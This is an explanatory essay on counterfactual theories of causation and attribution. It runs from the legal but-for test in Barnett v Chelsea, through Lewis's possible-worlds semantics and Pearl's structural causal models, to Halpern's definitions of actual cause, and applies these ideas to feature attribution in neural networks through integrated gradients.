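# Counterfactual reasoning as a basis for attribution and causal explanation

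## The but-for test and the parts of an attribution

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. A statement such as "if the brakes had worked, the car would have stopped" is a counterfactual. People use counterfactuals to make attributions, which assign an outcome, or shares in it, to particular causes. A court makes an attribution when it decides who must pay for an injury, and an engineer makes one when working out which part of a photograph led a program to label it "fireboat". Both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

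Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to build a theory of causation on that comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), forty years of argument have cast doubt on every simple version of the theory. Courts still start from the simplest version, and its parts are easiest to see in how they use it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

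Lawyers call the simple version the but-for test, under which C is a cause of E if E would not have occurred but for C. A standard illustration in English law is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (High Court, 1968, Nield J). Early on 1 January 1966, three night watchmen at a London college drank some tea and began to vomit. At about eight in the morning they went to the casualty department of the committee's hospital. According to PolyU's summary of the case, a nurse telephoned the casualty officer, who was himself unwell. He did not see the men, and told her to send them home to their own doctors. The men had swallowed arsenic, and one of them, Mr Barnett, died about five hours later. His widow sued for negligence.

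She had to establish that the hospital owed her husband a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused his death. She won on duty. The judge reasoned that a casualty department that shuts its doors and takes nobody in would have owed the men nothing, but these men had come inside and received bad advice. Thomas (2018), in *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care*, quotes the Supreme Court citing *Barnett* half a century later for the duty that a casualty department owes to people who arrive ill or injured. Mrs Barnett also won on breach, but she lost on causation. Even if the hospital had examined and admitted Mr Barnett as it should have, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time. He would have died anyway, so the negligence did not cause his death, and the court awarded no damages.

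This case has almost everything that normally tempts people to assign blame: someone was careless, a man died within hours, and that sort of carelessness can kill. The claim failed only because the counterfactual was missing, namely that the man would have lived if that person had taken care.

No court can be certain of a counterfactual, so the law sets a standard of proof. A speech on the UK Supreme Court's website gives the traditional rule: the claimant must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the negligence caused the loss. In medical cases, according to the Law Gazette, the claimant must prove a likelihood of at least 51 per cent that the patient would have fared better with proper care. Proving that the patient lost a chance of benefiting is not enough. A widow therefore fails on causation if her husband would have had a 40 per cent chance of survival with proper care, but succeeds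 if he would have had a 60 per cent chance. This cut-off is a rule about proof and not part of the idea of a cause, so someone with a different purpose could simply report the 40 per cent chance.

Responsibility requires more than passing the but-for test, usually a judgement about what the duty was for. In a well-known example from Lord Hoffmann, a doctor carelessly pronounces a mountaineer's knee fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb that he would otherwise have called off, and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor's mistake passes the but-for test, but the doctor is not liable, because the purpose of the duty was to protect the mountaineer from a failure of the knee.

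### Hume's definition and Lewis's sentence

The idea behind the test is much older than the case. Hume (1748), in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then gave what he took to be a restatement: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

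Hume's first definition of a cause concerns a regularity across many cases, while his second concerns what would have happened in a single case. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm and so fits the first definition, but smashing the barometer would not have prevented the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to understand how Hume could have confused the two, and notes that he never explored the second.

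Hume's own argument suggests one reason why the second definition was neglected for so long. He held that someone observing a single instance of cause and effect sees only one event following another. When one billiard ball strikes another and the second moves, nobody sees a connection between the two events. If so, nobody sees what the second ball would have done had the first stayed still. Later empiricists, who wanted knowledge to rest on observation, distrusted counterfactuals because they refer to possibilities that never came about. This became less of an obstacle only in the early 1970s, when the American philosopher David Lewis and others used comparisons between possible worlds to define exactly when a counterfactual is true.

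Lewis stated the guiding idea in 1973: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". The difference must be from what would have happened without the cause. Had the cause been absent, he wrote, its effects would have been absent too, "some of them, at least, and usually all". The qualification is needed because an effect can still occur without its cause if there is a backup.

Lewis's analysis concerns what philosophers call token or actual causation, in which one particular event causes another. "The arsenic killed Mr Barnett" is a claim of this kind, whereas "Arsenic kills people" is about a type of event and can be true whatever happened to Mr Barnett. The but-for test applies to particular events, although courts usually rely on evidence about types to decide whether it is met.

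### The same thought applied to a neural network

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) brought this reasoning to machine learning. A deep network is a program that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings learned from examples. The paper treats a network as a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In a photograph, the features are the pixel values, and the output might be the network's score for the label "fireboat". An attribution is a second list (a₁, …, aₙ), in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output F(x).

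Their definition makes every such list relative to a further input x′, called the baseline, and the paper's Remark 1 explains why. People commonly attribute outcomes by what the authors call counterfactual intuition, implicitly taking "the absence of the cause as a baseline for comparing outcomes" when they blame a cause. For a network, a single baseline input models that absence. The authors hold that most networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as the all-black image for object recognition.

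The remark gives a convincing reason to use a baseline, but its account of what the baseline does leaves out two differences between blaming a doctor and scoring a pixel.

The but-for test removes one candidate and leaves the rest of the situation in place. Replacing the photograph with a black image removes every feature at once. Comparing F(x) with F(x′) therefore gives the effect of the whole photograph, which an attribution method still has to divide among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues require the shares to add up to the total effect, a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′), a condition they call completeness. Their method, integrated gradients, computes the shares by adding up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from x′ to x.

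The other difference is how the baseline is chosen. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends an input with a score near zero, because the shares then account for nearly the whole output and a reader can mostly ignore the baseline. The engineer tries to meet this condition beforehand, whereas a court cannot choose its baseline by the outcome. Nield J had to consider the morning as it would have gone if the hospital had done its duty, and find whether Mr Barnett would still have died.

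### Five choices

Every attribution of this kind, in court or in software, depends on five choices. People often leave some of them unstated.

| Choice | In *Barnett* | In an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Mr Barnett's death | The score for one label |
| The candidate cause | The failure to examine and admit him | The value of each pixel |
| The baseline | The care that the hospital owed him | A black image |
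| What else may change | Whatever follows from better care; the poison and the hour of arrival stay as they were | The other pixels, in a way that depends on the method; the network stays as it was |
| The measure of difference | Death or survival, on the balance of probabilities | The gap between two scores |

A different choice in any row can reverse the answer. For example, the answer can depend on how the outcome is described. Suppose that proper care would have kept Mr Barnett alive only until the evening. His death at one in the afternoon would then have depended on the negligence, but his death from arsenic that day would not.

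The candidate cause in *Barnett* is an omission, and some philosophers hesitate to call omissions causes. Lewis came to accept that they can be, so that a gardener who fails to water the plants causes their death. He also insisted that cause and effect be distinct events. You would not have said "Hello" loudly if you had not said "Hello", but saying it did not cause you to say it loudly. Without this restriction, the but-for test would count a redescription of an event as its cause.

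The judgment depended mostly on the choice of baseline. The court asked what would have happened if the hospital had acted with proper care, and Mr Barnett would have died before that care could save him. If the court had instead compared the actual morning with one on which a doctor stood at the door with the antidote ready, the failure to treat him might well have counted as a cause.

The fourth choice, which is easy to overlook, is what else changes along with the cause. Some later events have to change too for the comparison to be useful, since admission to a ward would save nobody if no treatment followed. In a photograph, one can darken a single pixel or darken its neighbours as well, and both are valid counterfactuals. The score may hardly change when one pixel is darkened, because the pixels around it carry much the same information, but it drops sharply when all of them are darkened.

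A yes-or-no measure suits a court, which must either award damages or refuse them. A network's score comes in degrees, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that exact accounting matters most when someone uses the score itself, as an insurer does with a model that sets premiums from people's credit records.

### Whether, how much, and why

Someone who asks "What caused it?" may want to know whether one candidate caused the outcome, how much of the outcome to attribute to each of several candidates, or why the outcome happened. A method that answers one of these questions may not help with the others.

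A toy model with two features shows the difference between identifying causes and dividing the output among them. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both features are 1. The actual input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Setting either feature alone to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the but-for test correctly identifies each as a cause. Each feature therefore makes a difference of 1, but these differences cannot serve as shares because they sum to 2, while the output rose by only 1 above the baseline. Dividing the total requires a further rule, such as half each, which the but-for test does not provide.

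An explanation requires still more. The arsenic passes the but-for test for Mr Barnett's death, but so do his thirst, his having taken the job, and his birth, and hardly anyone would offer those three as the reason he died. A good explanation picks out the arsenic, adds that no antidote could have reached him in time, and connects these facts to how arsenic works in general. In the toy model, "half each" divides the credit between the two features, while the explanation is that the output requires both features and both were present.

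### Events in the world and outputs of a model

An attribution can concern an event, such as a death, or the output that a model computes from its inputs. These are different claims, even if the arithmetic looks alike. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the credit went to pixels on the leaf where the insect sat. This may accurately describe the network, because an object's surroundings can contribute to a prediction, but the leaf does not make the insect a cabbage butterfly. The same distinction matters for a medical use they propose, showing doctors the part of a scan that led a network to predict a disease. A bright patch in the attribution marks what raised the network's score, which could be a sign of the disease or a quirk of the scanner that happened to accompany the disease in the training examples.

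Attribution to inputs also treats the model as fixed. It divides credit only among input features, so the network's parameters, its training data and the engineers' decisions receive none, even though they all helped produce the output. Someone who wants to know why a lender's software rejected an applicant may care more about those causes than about anything on the application form.

Anyone with access to the network can test this one counterfactual by feeding it the black image and reading off F(x′). Other difficulties remain. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that when an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault is in the model or the method. But two people can at least check the score at the baseline. Nobody could rerun the morning of 1 January 1966 with the watchmen admitted to hospital, so Nield J had to infer the outcome from what doctors knew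 about arsenic and how long an antidote would have taken to arrive.

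## Working out what would have happened without the cause

In *Barnett*, Nield J kept most of what really happened that morning and changed only the hospital's conduct and what followed from it. Anyone who works out a counterfactual does something similar, but it is hard to state a general rule for what to keep. David Lewis's rule is to compare whole possible worlds, while the computer scientist Judea Pearl's is to change one equation in a model and recalculate the rest.

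### Closest worlds

"If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room, even though striking a match does not guarantee a flame, because the match also needs oxygen. One might therefore say that the striking, the laws of nature and certain other truths together entail the lighting. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, recounts a difficulty that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947 about which other truths we may use. They must be "cotenable" with the striking, which seems to mean that they would still hold if someone had struck the match. That condition is itself a counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

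Robert Stalnaker and Lewis avoided the circle by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On Lewis's definition, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. It also holds trivially if A is impossible. If there is always a single most similar world where A is true, the definition only requires C to be true in that world. For example, the actual room has oxygen, so the most similar world in which someone strikes the match also has oxygen in the room, and the match lights.

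This definition explains why adding to the if-clause can make a true counterfactual false. The match would light if struck, but it would not light if struck in a vacuum. Collins compares ignoring this to inferring that, because the nearest town has no bank, the nearest town with a restaurant has no bank either. The definition also explains why we cannot safely chain counterfactuals together. "If A, then B" and "if B, then C" do not entail "if A, then C", because the closest B-world may be a different world from the closest A-world.

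### What makes a world close

Everyday judgements of similarity would give the wrong answers. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (Dunn 2011) discusses Lewis's example that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Assuming the button worked, this seems true, even though a world in which Nixon presses it, the signal fizzles out and life goes on looks much more like ours than a world in ruins.

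Lewis answered with a special ranking in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). It has four rules, which Dohrn (2019), in *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?*, sets out in order of importance:

1. Avoid large and varied breaches of the actual laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
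3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

Lewis called a breach of our laws a miracle. He needed miracles because he assumed that the laws are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. Without a miracle, a world in which Nixon presses the button would have to differ from ours throughout its past. If a miracle makes a few extra neurons fire in his head shortly beforehand, all of history up to that moment can stay as it was. The missiles then launch without any further breach of the laws. Stopping the signal would take another miracle, and the world would still match ours only approximately afterward, since Nixon's memories and fingerprints would be different.

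Because the ranking keeps the past fixed, it also implies that a storm does not depend on the fall of a barometer. A drop in air pressure causes both. In the closest world where the barometer stays steady, the pressure still drops, the instrument fails to register it, and the storm arrives. One could reach the opposite conclusion by arguing that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have dropped, and then there would have been no storm. Lewis called the first step of this argument a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from a change in an effect to a change in its earlier cause, and he barred such counterfactuals from tests of causation.

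Backtracking is good reasoning for other purposes. Collins gives the example of someone who says that if she had jumped out of the window, there would have to have been a safety net, because she is not crazy. Her reasoning is about what a jump would have been evidence of. To work out what a jump would have done to her, we should assume that there was still no net below.

The imagined past has to differ from the actual past some time before the change, because something must lead to the change. For Mr Barnett to see a doctor, either the sick casualty officer would have had to get up or the nurse would have had to find another doctor. The ranking does not obviously favour one over the other, and in a closer case the choice could matter. It made no difference in this case because the antidote would have come too late either way.

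### The egg that Gretta never cracked

Lewis could have ruled out backtracking by stipulating that the past stays fixed. He did not, because he thought backward causation was conceivable and he wanted to explain the direction of causation by the direction of counterfactual dependence. His four rules do not distinguish earlier from later, so the asymmetry has to come from some fact about our world. Lewis thought it came from the traces that events leave behind.

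In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga tested this idea on a simple case. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. One world in which she doesn't crack the egg matches ours until shortly before 8:00, when a small miracle makes her put it back in the refrigerator. In a rival world, she also never cracks the egg, but a miracle at 8:05 makes everything afterward match our world. If the later miracle could be just as small, Lewis would have no reason to rank the rival world as less similar to ours.

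Lewis thought that the miracle would have to be enormous. By 8:05 there are bits of egg on the pan, and Gretta remembers cracking the egg. Elga adds a neighbour who has videotaped it. If Gretta had not cracked the egg, a miracle at 8:05 would apparently have to create all of this false evidence at once.

Elga's reply relies on Newtonian mechanics, which he assumes for simplicity and whose laws allow any process to run in reverse. If we trace the actual events back from 8:05 to 8:00, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on the egg, which uncooks, comes back together and rises into its shell. This happens only if the molecules' positions and motions match with extraordinary precision. If we move a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and trace events back from there, the disturbance spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the waves never form, and the egg stays where it is. As we go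 further back, it cools and eventually rots.

Viewed forwards in time, that altered history has a puddle of rotten slime forming in the pan long ago. The slime gradually became fresher and warmer, until at 8:05 it looked just like a recently cracked and cooked egg. Gretta's false memory and the neighbour's false videotape arose through equally improbable processes. All of this is lawful apart from one small miracle at 8:05, and from then on the world matches ours exactly. Lewis wrongly assumed that the false traces could not already exist before the miracle.

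According to Dunn, the error is Lewis's claim that many separate traces each suffice, given the laws, for the event that left them. In Lewis's example, a wave spreads out from a point, and every small part of it supposedly determines what happened at the source. But a small region of space could be in the same state without being part of any such wave. Deducing what happened at the source from the laws requires the complete state of the world at a single time. A videotape still makes it reasonable to believe that Gretta cracked the egg, which is enough for a court, but the ranking depends only on breaches of law and exact match.

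If the two worlds tie, it is no longer true that there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05 without the cracking. Nobody accepts that result, so the replies to Elga all try to rank his world as less similar to the actual one. Lewis himself suggested that "counter-entropic funnybusiness" should count against a world much as a miracle does. Dunn makes this more precise by adding a rule against breaking the laws of the special sciences, among which he includes thermodynamics. The egg in Elga's world breaks the second law of thermodynamics by drawing heat from cooler surroundings. Dohrn objects that such a general rule goes too far, because a biologist's counterfactuals should respect the laws of biology but need not respect those of economics. He thinks Lewis's original ranking might still work if some fundamental law turns out to underlie the thermodynamic asymmetry.

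Jonathan Schaffer proposed a different repair, and Boris Kment proposed a similar one. Schaffer counts a match with the actual world only in regions that are causally independent of whether the if-clause is true. The cooked egg, the memory and the videotape all depend causally on the cracking, so matching them does not count. Dohrn considers this the most promising answer to Elga. It also comes closest to what people do when they hold the hour of the watchmen's arrival fixed and let the treatment change. However, it uses causation to decide which counterfactuals are true, but Lewis wanted to define causation in terms of counterfactuals.

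### Changing one equation

Pearl's procedure uses causal information from the outset. A structural causal model consists of variables and an equation for each one, which either gives its value in terms of other variables or takes it from outside the model. Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* adapts an example of Pearl's in which two riflemen aim at a deserter. Each fires if and only if the captain gives the order, and the deserter dies if at least one of them fires. In fact, the captain gives no order and nobody fires.

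To work out what would have happened if the left rifleman had fired, we intervene by replacing his equation with "the left rifleman fires" and leaving everything else alone. The captain is still silent, the right rifleman still holds his fire, and the deserter dies. Someone reasoning by backtracking would instead conclude that the captain must have given the order and that both men fired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that replacing the equation has much the same effect as Lewis's small miracle, since it brings about the change without disturbing what came before.

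The equations have a direction, so we cannot infer "B depends on A" from "A depends on B". Gallow illustrates this with a bathroom scale. If you put one foot on the floor, the display changes, but resetting the display to zero does not make you weightless. Resetting it is an intervention on the display, whereas lifting you off the scale is an intervention on the force, which brings the display to zero through the ordinary link between the two.

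The procedure works only if replacing one equation leaves the others intact, a property called modularity. In Gallow's example, someone could keep you off a scale by putting a dead five-pound rat on it. Your force on the scale would then be zero, but the display would show 5, because the rat has changed the equation that links your force to the display.

### The three steps in numbers

Suppose that a student has four days of coaching (D), does three mock papers (M) and gains eleven marks in an exam (Y). The model is

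M = 0.5D + U

Y = 2M + D + V

Each day of coaching leads a student to do half a paper more and adds one mark directly. Each paper adds two marks. U stands for everything else that affects how many papers she does, and V for everything else that affects her marks. How many marks would she have gained without coaching?

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) calls the three steps of Pearl's procedure abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, we infer the background conditions U and V from what we observed. Since 3 = 0.5 × 4 + U, U must be 1, and since 11 = 2 × 3 + 4 + V, V must also be 1. In the action step, we set D to 0. In the prediction step, we recompute M and Y with the same U and V, which gives M = 1 and Y = 2 × 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. Without coaching, she would have done one paper and gained three marks.

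Abduction makes the answer specific to this student. If U and V average zero across all students, the average mark without coaching would be 0. This student would have gained 3 without it, because she does an extra paper on her own and picks up an extra mark from elsewhere.

We can also ask what would have happened if she had received no coaching but still done three papers. This takes two interventions, setting D to 0 and M to 3, and gives Y = 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

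| Situation | D | M | Y | Marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4 | 3 | 11 | none |
| No coaching | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| No coaching, papers kept at three | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Coaching as before, papers cut to one | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

"The effect of coaching" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the number of mock papers may change. The effect is eight marks if the number may change and four if it is held fixed. A parent deciding whether the coaching was worth the money should use eight, because the extra papers were part of what it achieved. A coach who wants to know whether the lessons did anything beyond getting her to practise should use four. The same choice arises in theories of actual causation, where holding a witness set fixed can reveal a dependence that a backup hides.

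### Setting a value and observing it

In the last row of the table, someone intervenes to set the number of mock papers to one, perhaps because the school has only one left to give her. Her coaching stays at four days and she gains seven marks. A teacher who knows the equations and that U and V are both 1, but not how much coaching she had, would expect a different result. The teacher sees that she did one paper, works out from M = 0.5D + 1 that she had no coaching, and expects her to gain three marks.

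Both calculations start from M = 1, but their results differ by four marks. The teacher conditions on an observation, which means using it as evidence about everything connected with it, including its causes. An intervention gives no evidence about the papers' usual causes, because it cuts the link between them and the papers. Similarly, a steady barometer is a reason to expect fair weather, unless someone has jammed the needle. Anyone who removes a feature from the input to a predictive model must also choose between conditioning and intervening.

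Park and colleagues ask two similar questions about a student who skipped a revision class and failed. Would she have passed if someone had forced her to attend? Would she have passed if we had observed her attending? If keen students are more likely to attend, observing her attend would suggest that she was keener than she actually was, and some of the increase in her chance of passing would be due to that keenness. To attribute her failure to missing the class, we need to answer the question about forcing her to attend.

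Conditioning belongs in the abduction step of Pearl's procedure, where we infer U and V from the facts of the actual case. It is a mistake to condition on the imagined change as well, as if it were another of those facts.

### Do counterfactuals come first?

On Lewis's view, laws and particular facts determine which worlds are close, closeness determines which counterfactuals are true, and counterfactuals determine what causes what. Pearl starts from the equations, which he takes to represent the basic mechanisms of a system, and derives the counterfactuals from them. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock use Pearl's models but read each equation as a summary of counterfactuals, so their view is closer to Lewis's.

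Gallow argues that true counterfactuals are not enough to make a model correct. Suppose that a window breaks if Suzy or Billy throws a rock at it, and that Suzy throws and Billy does not. A model with the single equation "the window breaks if either throws" can get every counterfactual about the window right. But it treats the two throws as independent, so it is wrong if Suzy would have held back had Billy thrown. We can add a requirement that rules this out, but it is harder to ensure modularity, which means that the remaining equations still describe real dependences after any series of interventions. Gallow concludes that no finite list of counterfactuals can guarantee this.

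Gallow proposes instead that an equation is correct when it holds throughout a suitable range of possibilities, and that supposing changes in the other variables must never take us outside that range. This secures modularity, but we still have to say which possibilities are relevant, and Gallow borrows the counterfactual theorist's method of selecting them. His argument therefore counts against reducing a model to a list of counterfactuals, but it does not remove the problem of closeness that troubled Lewis.

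Schaffer accepts that we may not be able to define causation without using counterfactuals, or counterfactuals without using causation. He holds that the arrangement of events in the world still fixes both the causal and the counterfactual facts. This seems reasonable as an account of what determines those facts, but it gives up Lewis's goal of a non-circular definition of causation in terms of counterfactuals.

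Park and colleagues question the assumption, usual among Pearl's followers, that a theory of counterfactuals has to be built on interventions. People often compare scenarios in which nobody intervenes on anything. Their framework assigns joint probabilities to events in the actual and imagined worlds, and the user specifies how much the two worlds share. Lewis and Pearl make them share as much as possible. In the coaching example, V might be luck on the day of the exam. If we keep the student's luck, she gains three marks without coaching, but if we draw it afresh from a distribution that averages zero, she gains two on average. An attribution still needs an intervention, since its purpose is to find what the cause contributed, but the framework makes explicit the choice of what the worlds share, which Pearl's procedure settles automatically.

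### Justifying the model

Someone who has to defend an attribution can leave much of this dispute unsettled. Even if counterfactuals are more basic than causes, nobody can observe what would have happened to this student without coaching. We have to infer it from what we know about coaching, mock papers and exams, and most of that knowledge is causal. We can legitimately use well-established causal claims to reach a new one. But the three-mark figure follows from the equations, so it cannot be evidence for them.

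The model's fit to the facts is little evidence that its answer is right, because a different model can fit them too and give a different answer. Suppose coaching doesn't affect how many mock papers students do, but students who do more papers sign up for more coaching. We then replace the equation for M with D = 2M + U′ and keep the equation for Y. The observed values still fit, with U′ = −2 and V = 1. But when we set D to 0, M stays at 3 and Y comes to 7, so going without coaching now lowers her score by four marks instead of eight. A correlation between coaching and mock papers across the whole school would fit either model. The school could tell them apart by assigning days of coaching at random and seeing whether the number of papers changed.

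Even a perfect trial would not establish how much coaching helped one particular student, because it measures averages. Suppose the trial finds that students do half a paper more for each day of coaching. This student might be unusually responsive, doing three-quarters of a paper for each day and none of her own accord. She would still have done three papers and gained eleven marks. Without coaching, however, she would have done no papers and gained one mark, so the coaching would have added ten marks. To claim that it added eight, one needs some reason to think she responds as the average student does, such as her record in earlier terms when she had less coaching.

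## Causes whose removal changes nothing

Someone can know exactly what would have happened without an event and still get the cause wrong. Suppose two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Removing either shot alone would not have saved him, so by the but-for test neither shot caused his death. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more causes operate at once and each would have been enough by itself.

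The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the effect but another would have produced it if the first had not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. A pulls her trigger, and B sees this and holds his fire. If A had not taken aim, B would have shot the dictator himself, so the death does not depend on what A did, even though A killed him.

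Applying the but-for test to groups is reasonable in the soldiers' case but not in the assassins'. The dictator would have lived if neither assassin had acted, so the two together pass the test, but this puts A, who shot him, on the same footing as B, who only aimed at him. Lewis thought that cases like the soldiers' were unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Preemption is harder to set aside because people do have a clear judgement about it, and the but-for test contradicts that judgement.

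### Lewis's three repairs

Lewis's 1973 answer was that c causes e if a chain of actual events leads from c to e and each event in the chain depends on the one before. A's bullet would not have been halfway to the dictator if A had not taken aim. The death depends on the bullet being there, because by then B has already held his fire and would not have shot if the bullet had vanished in mid-air. This second step relies on the ban on backtracking. If we could reason that without a bullet in flight A must never have fired, then B would have shot after all, and the death would not depend on A's bullet. A's aim is therefore a cause of the death, while B's is not, because no such chain leads from it to the death.

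Chains of counterfactual dependence can identify the cause in early preemption, where the backup stops before the main process has finished, but not in late preemption, where the backup stops only because the effect has already happened. In an example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had stood. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on any event between Suzy's throw and the shattering, so no chain of dependence connects the two.

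Lewis rejected the view that Billy's rock would have caused a different shattering just because the glass would have broken slightly later and flown another way. Treating it as different would make the actual shattering depend on Suzy's throw, but the same standard would count too many things as causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, and a death at a different time is a different death, then the victim's dinner is one of the causes of the death.

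In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed a comparison with a simpler case, in which Suzy throws her rock exactly as she did but Billy and his rock are absent. In that case, the shattering of the bottle depends on her throw. The process leading from her throw to the shattering is intrinsically the same in both cases, so Lewis said that the actual shattering "quasi-depends" on her throw, and he counted quasi-dependence as a link in a causal chain. The shattering does not quasi-depend on Billy's throw, because his rock never reached an intact bottle.

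Quasi-dependence gives the wrong result when both processes run to completion. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both and advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. But if the sergeant had given the same shout with no major present, the advance would have depended on it. The process leading from his shout to the advance could be the same in both cases, so the actual advance quasi-depends on his shout too. Jonathan Schaffer first described such cases, which he called trumping.

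Lewis's last theory, from 2000, replaced dependence with influence. One event influences another if a substantial range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred, and causes are linked to their effects by chains of influence. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference. Similarly, the bottle would have broken differently if Suzy's rock had been lighter, but not if Billy's had been.

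But Billy has some influence too. If he had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, the bottle would have shattered sooner. Lewis has to dismiss this alteration as too distant, so he needs a measure of distance that excludes it but admits similar alterations to Suzy's throw. The theory also counts too many things as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but most people would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. The theory also makes the victim's dinner a cause again, and Lewis had rejected the appeal to a different shattering for that same fault.

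### Holding Billy's miss fixed

Structural causal models suggest another repair. Let each variable be 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not: ST and BT for the throws by Suzy and Billy, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Both children throw, and the equations are

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

If we set ST, the variable for Suzy's throw, to 0, her rock does not hit, so Billy's does, and the bottle shatters anyway. But Billy's rock actually missed. If we hold that fact fixed and set ST to 0, the bottle survives.

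Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, turned this idea into a general definition. X may be one variable or several. Relative to a model and its background conditions, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and some alternative value x′, such that the outcome would not occur if we set X to x′ and held every variable in W at its actual value.
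- **AC3.** X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The witness set W may be empty, so every event that passes the but-for test counts as a cause under this definition. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

| What we set or hold | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
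| Nothing (both throw) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST = 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT = 0, with SH held at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that Suzy's throw is a cause, with BH as the witness set. The same test fails for Billy's throw. For the bottle to survive without it, we would have to set SH to 0, but AC2 allows only actual values, and the actual value of SH is 1. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that finds every actual cause in a model of this kind. For the bottle, it returns two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock's hitting. The computation required in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the model, but they show that the method is practical for up to 15 variables.

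The third row describes an odd situation in which Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still does not hit. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) concede that holding variables fixed looks ad hoc at first, but they defend it with an example in which an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through the lender's opinion of how reliable men and women are. Someone who considers salary a legitimate factor may want to know what gender contributed through salary alone. To find out, they change the gender and hold the opinion at its actual value. The coach did the same thing by holding the number of mock papers at three. In the bottle example, the route of interest runs from Suzy's throw through her hit, and Billy's rock is not on it.

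The definition gives this result only if the model includes the variables SH and BH. A coarser model with the single equation BS = ST or BT gets every counterfactual about the throws and the bottle right, but Suzy's and Billy's throws have the same role in it. The same model would fit a case in which both rocks hit the bottle at the same time.

### When both rocks land

Suppose the two rocks land together, and either alone would have broken the bottle. The equation for Billy's rock becomes BH = BT, and every variable is 1. If we take away Suzy's throw, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change this, because those values are all 1. Her throw is therefore not a cause under Halpern's modified definition, and neither is Billy's. If we remove both throws by setting ST and BT to 0, the bottle doesn't break, so the two throws together are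 a cause. Halpern calls each throw part of a cause, and he suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense.

Under the definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001, and under their updated version of 2005, each throw is instead a cause by itself. Both definitions allow the variables in W to take values that they did not actually have, so we can suppose that Billy did not throw. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw.

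Setting W to imagined values can make the wrong events count as causes. In the original story, where Suzy's rock arrives first, we could suppose that Suzy did not throw, which would make Billy's throw a cause. The earlier definitions prevent this with a further condition. Roughly, with W set to its imagined values, the candidate cause must still bring about the outcome even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition, because if we suppose that Suzy did not throw and return BH to its actual value of 0, nothing hits the bottle. The modified definition doesn't need the condition, because it keeps W at its actual values.

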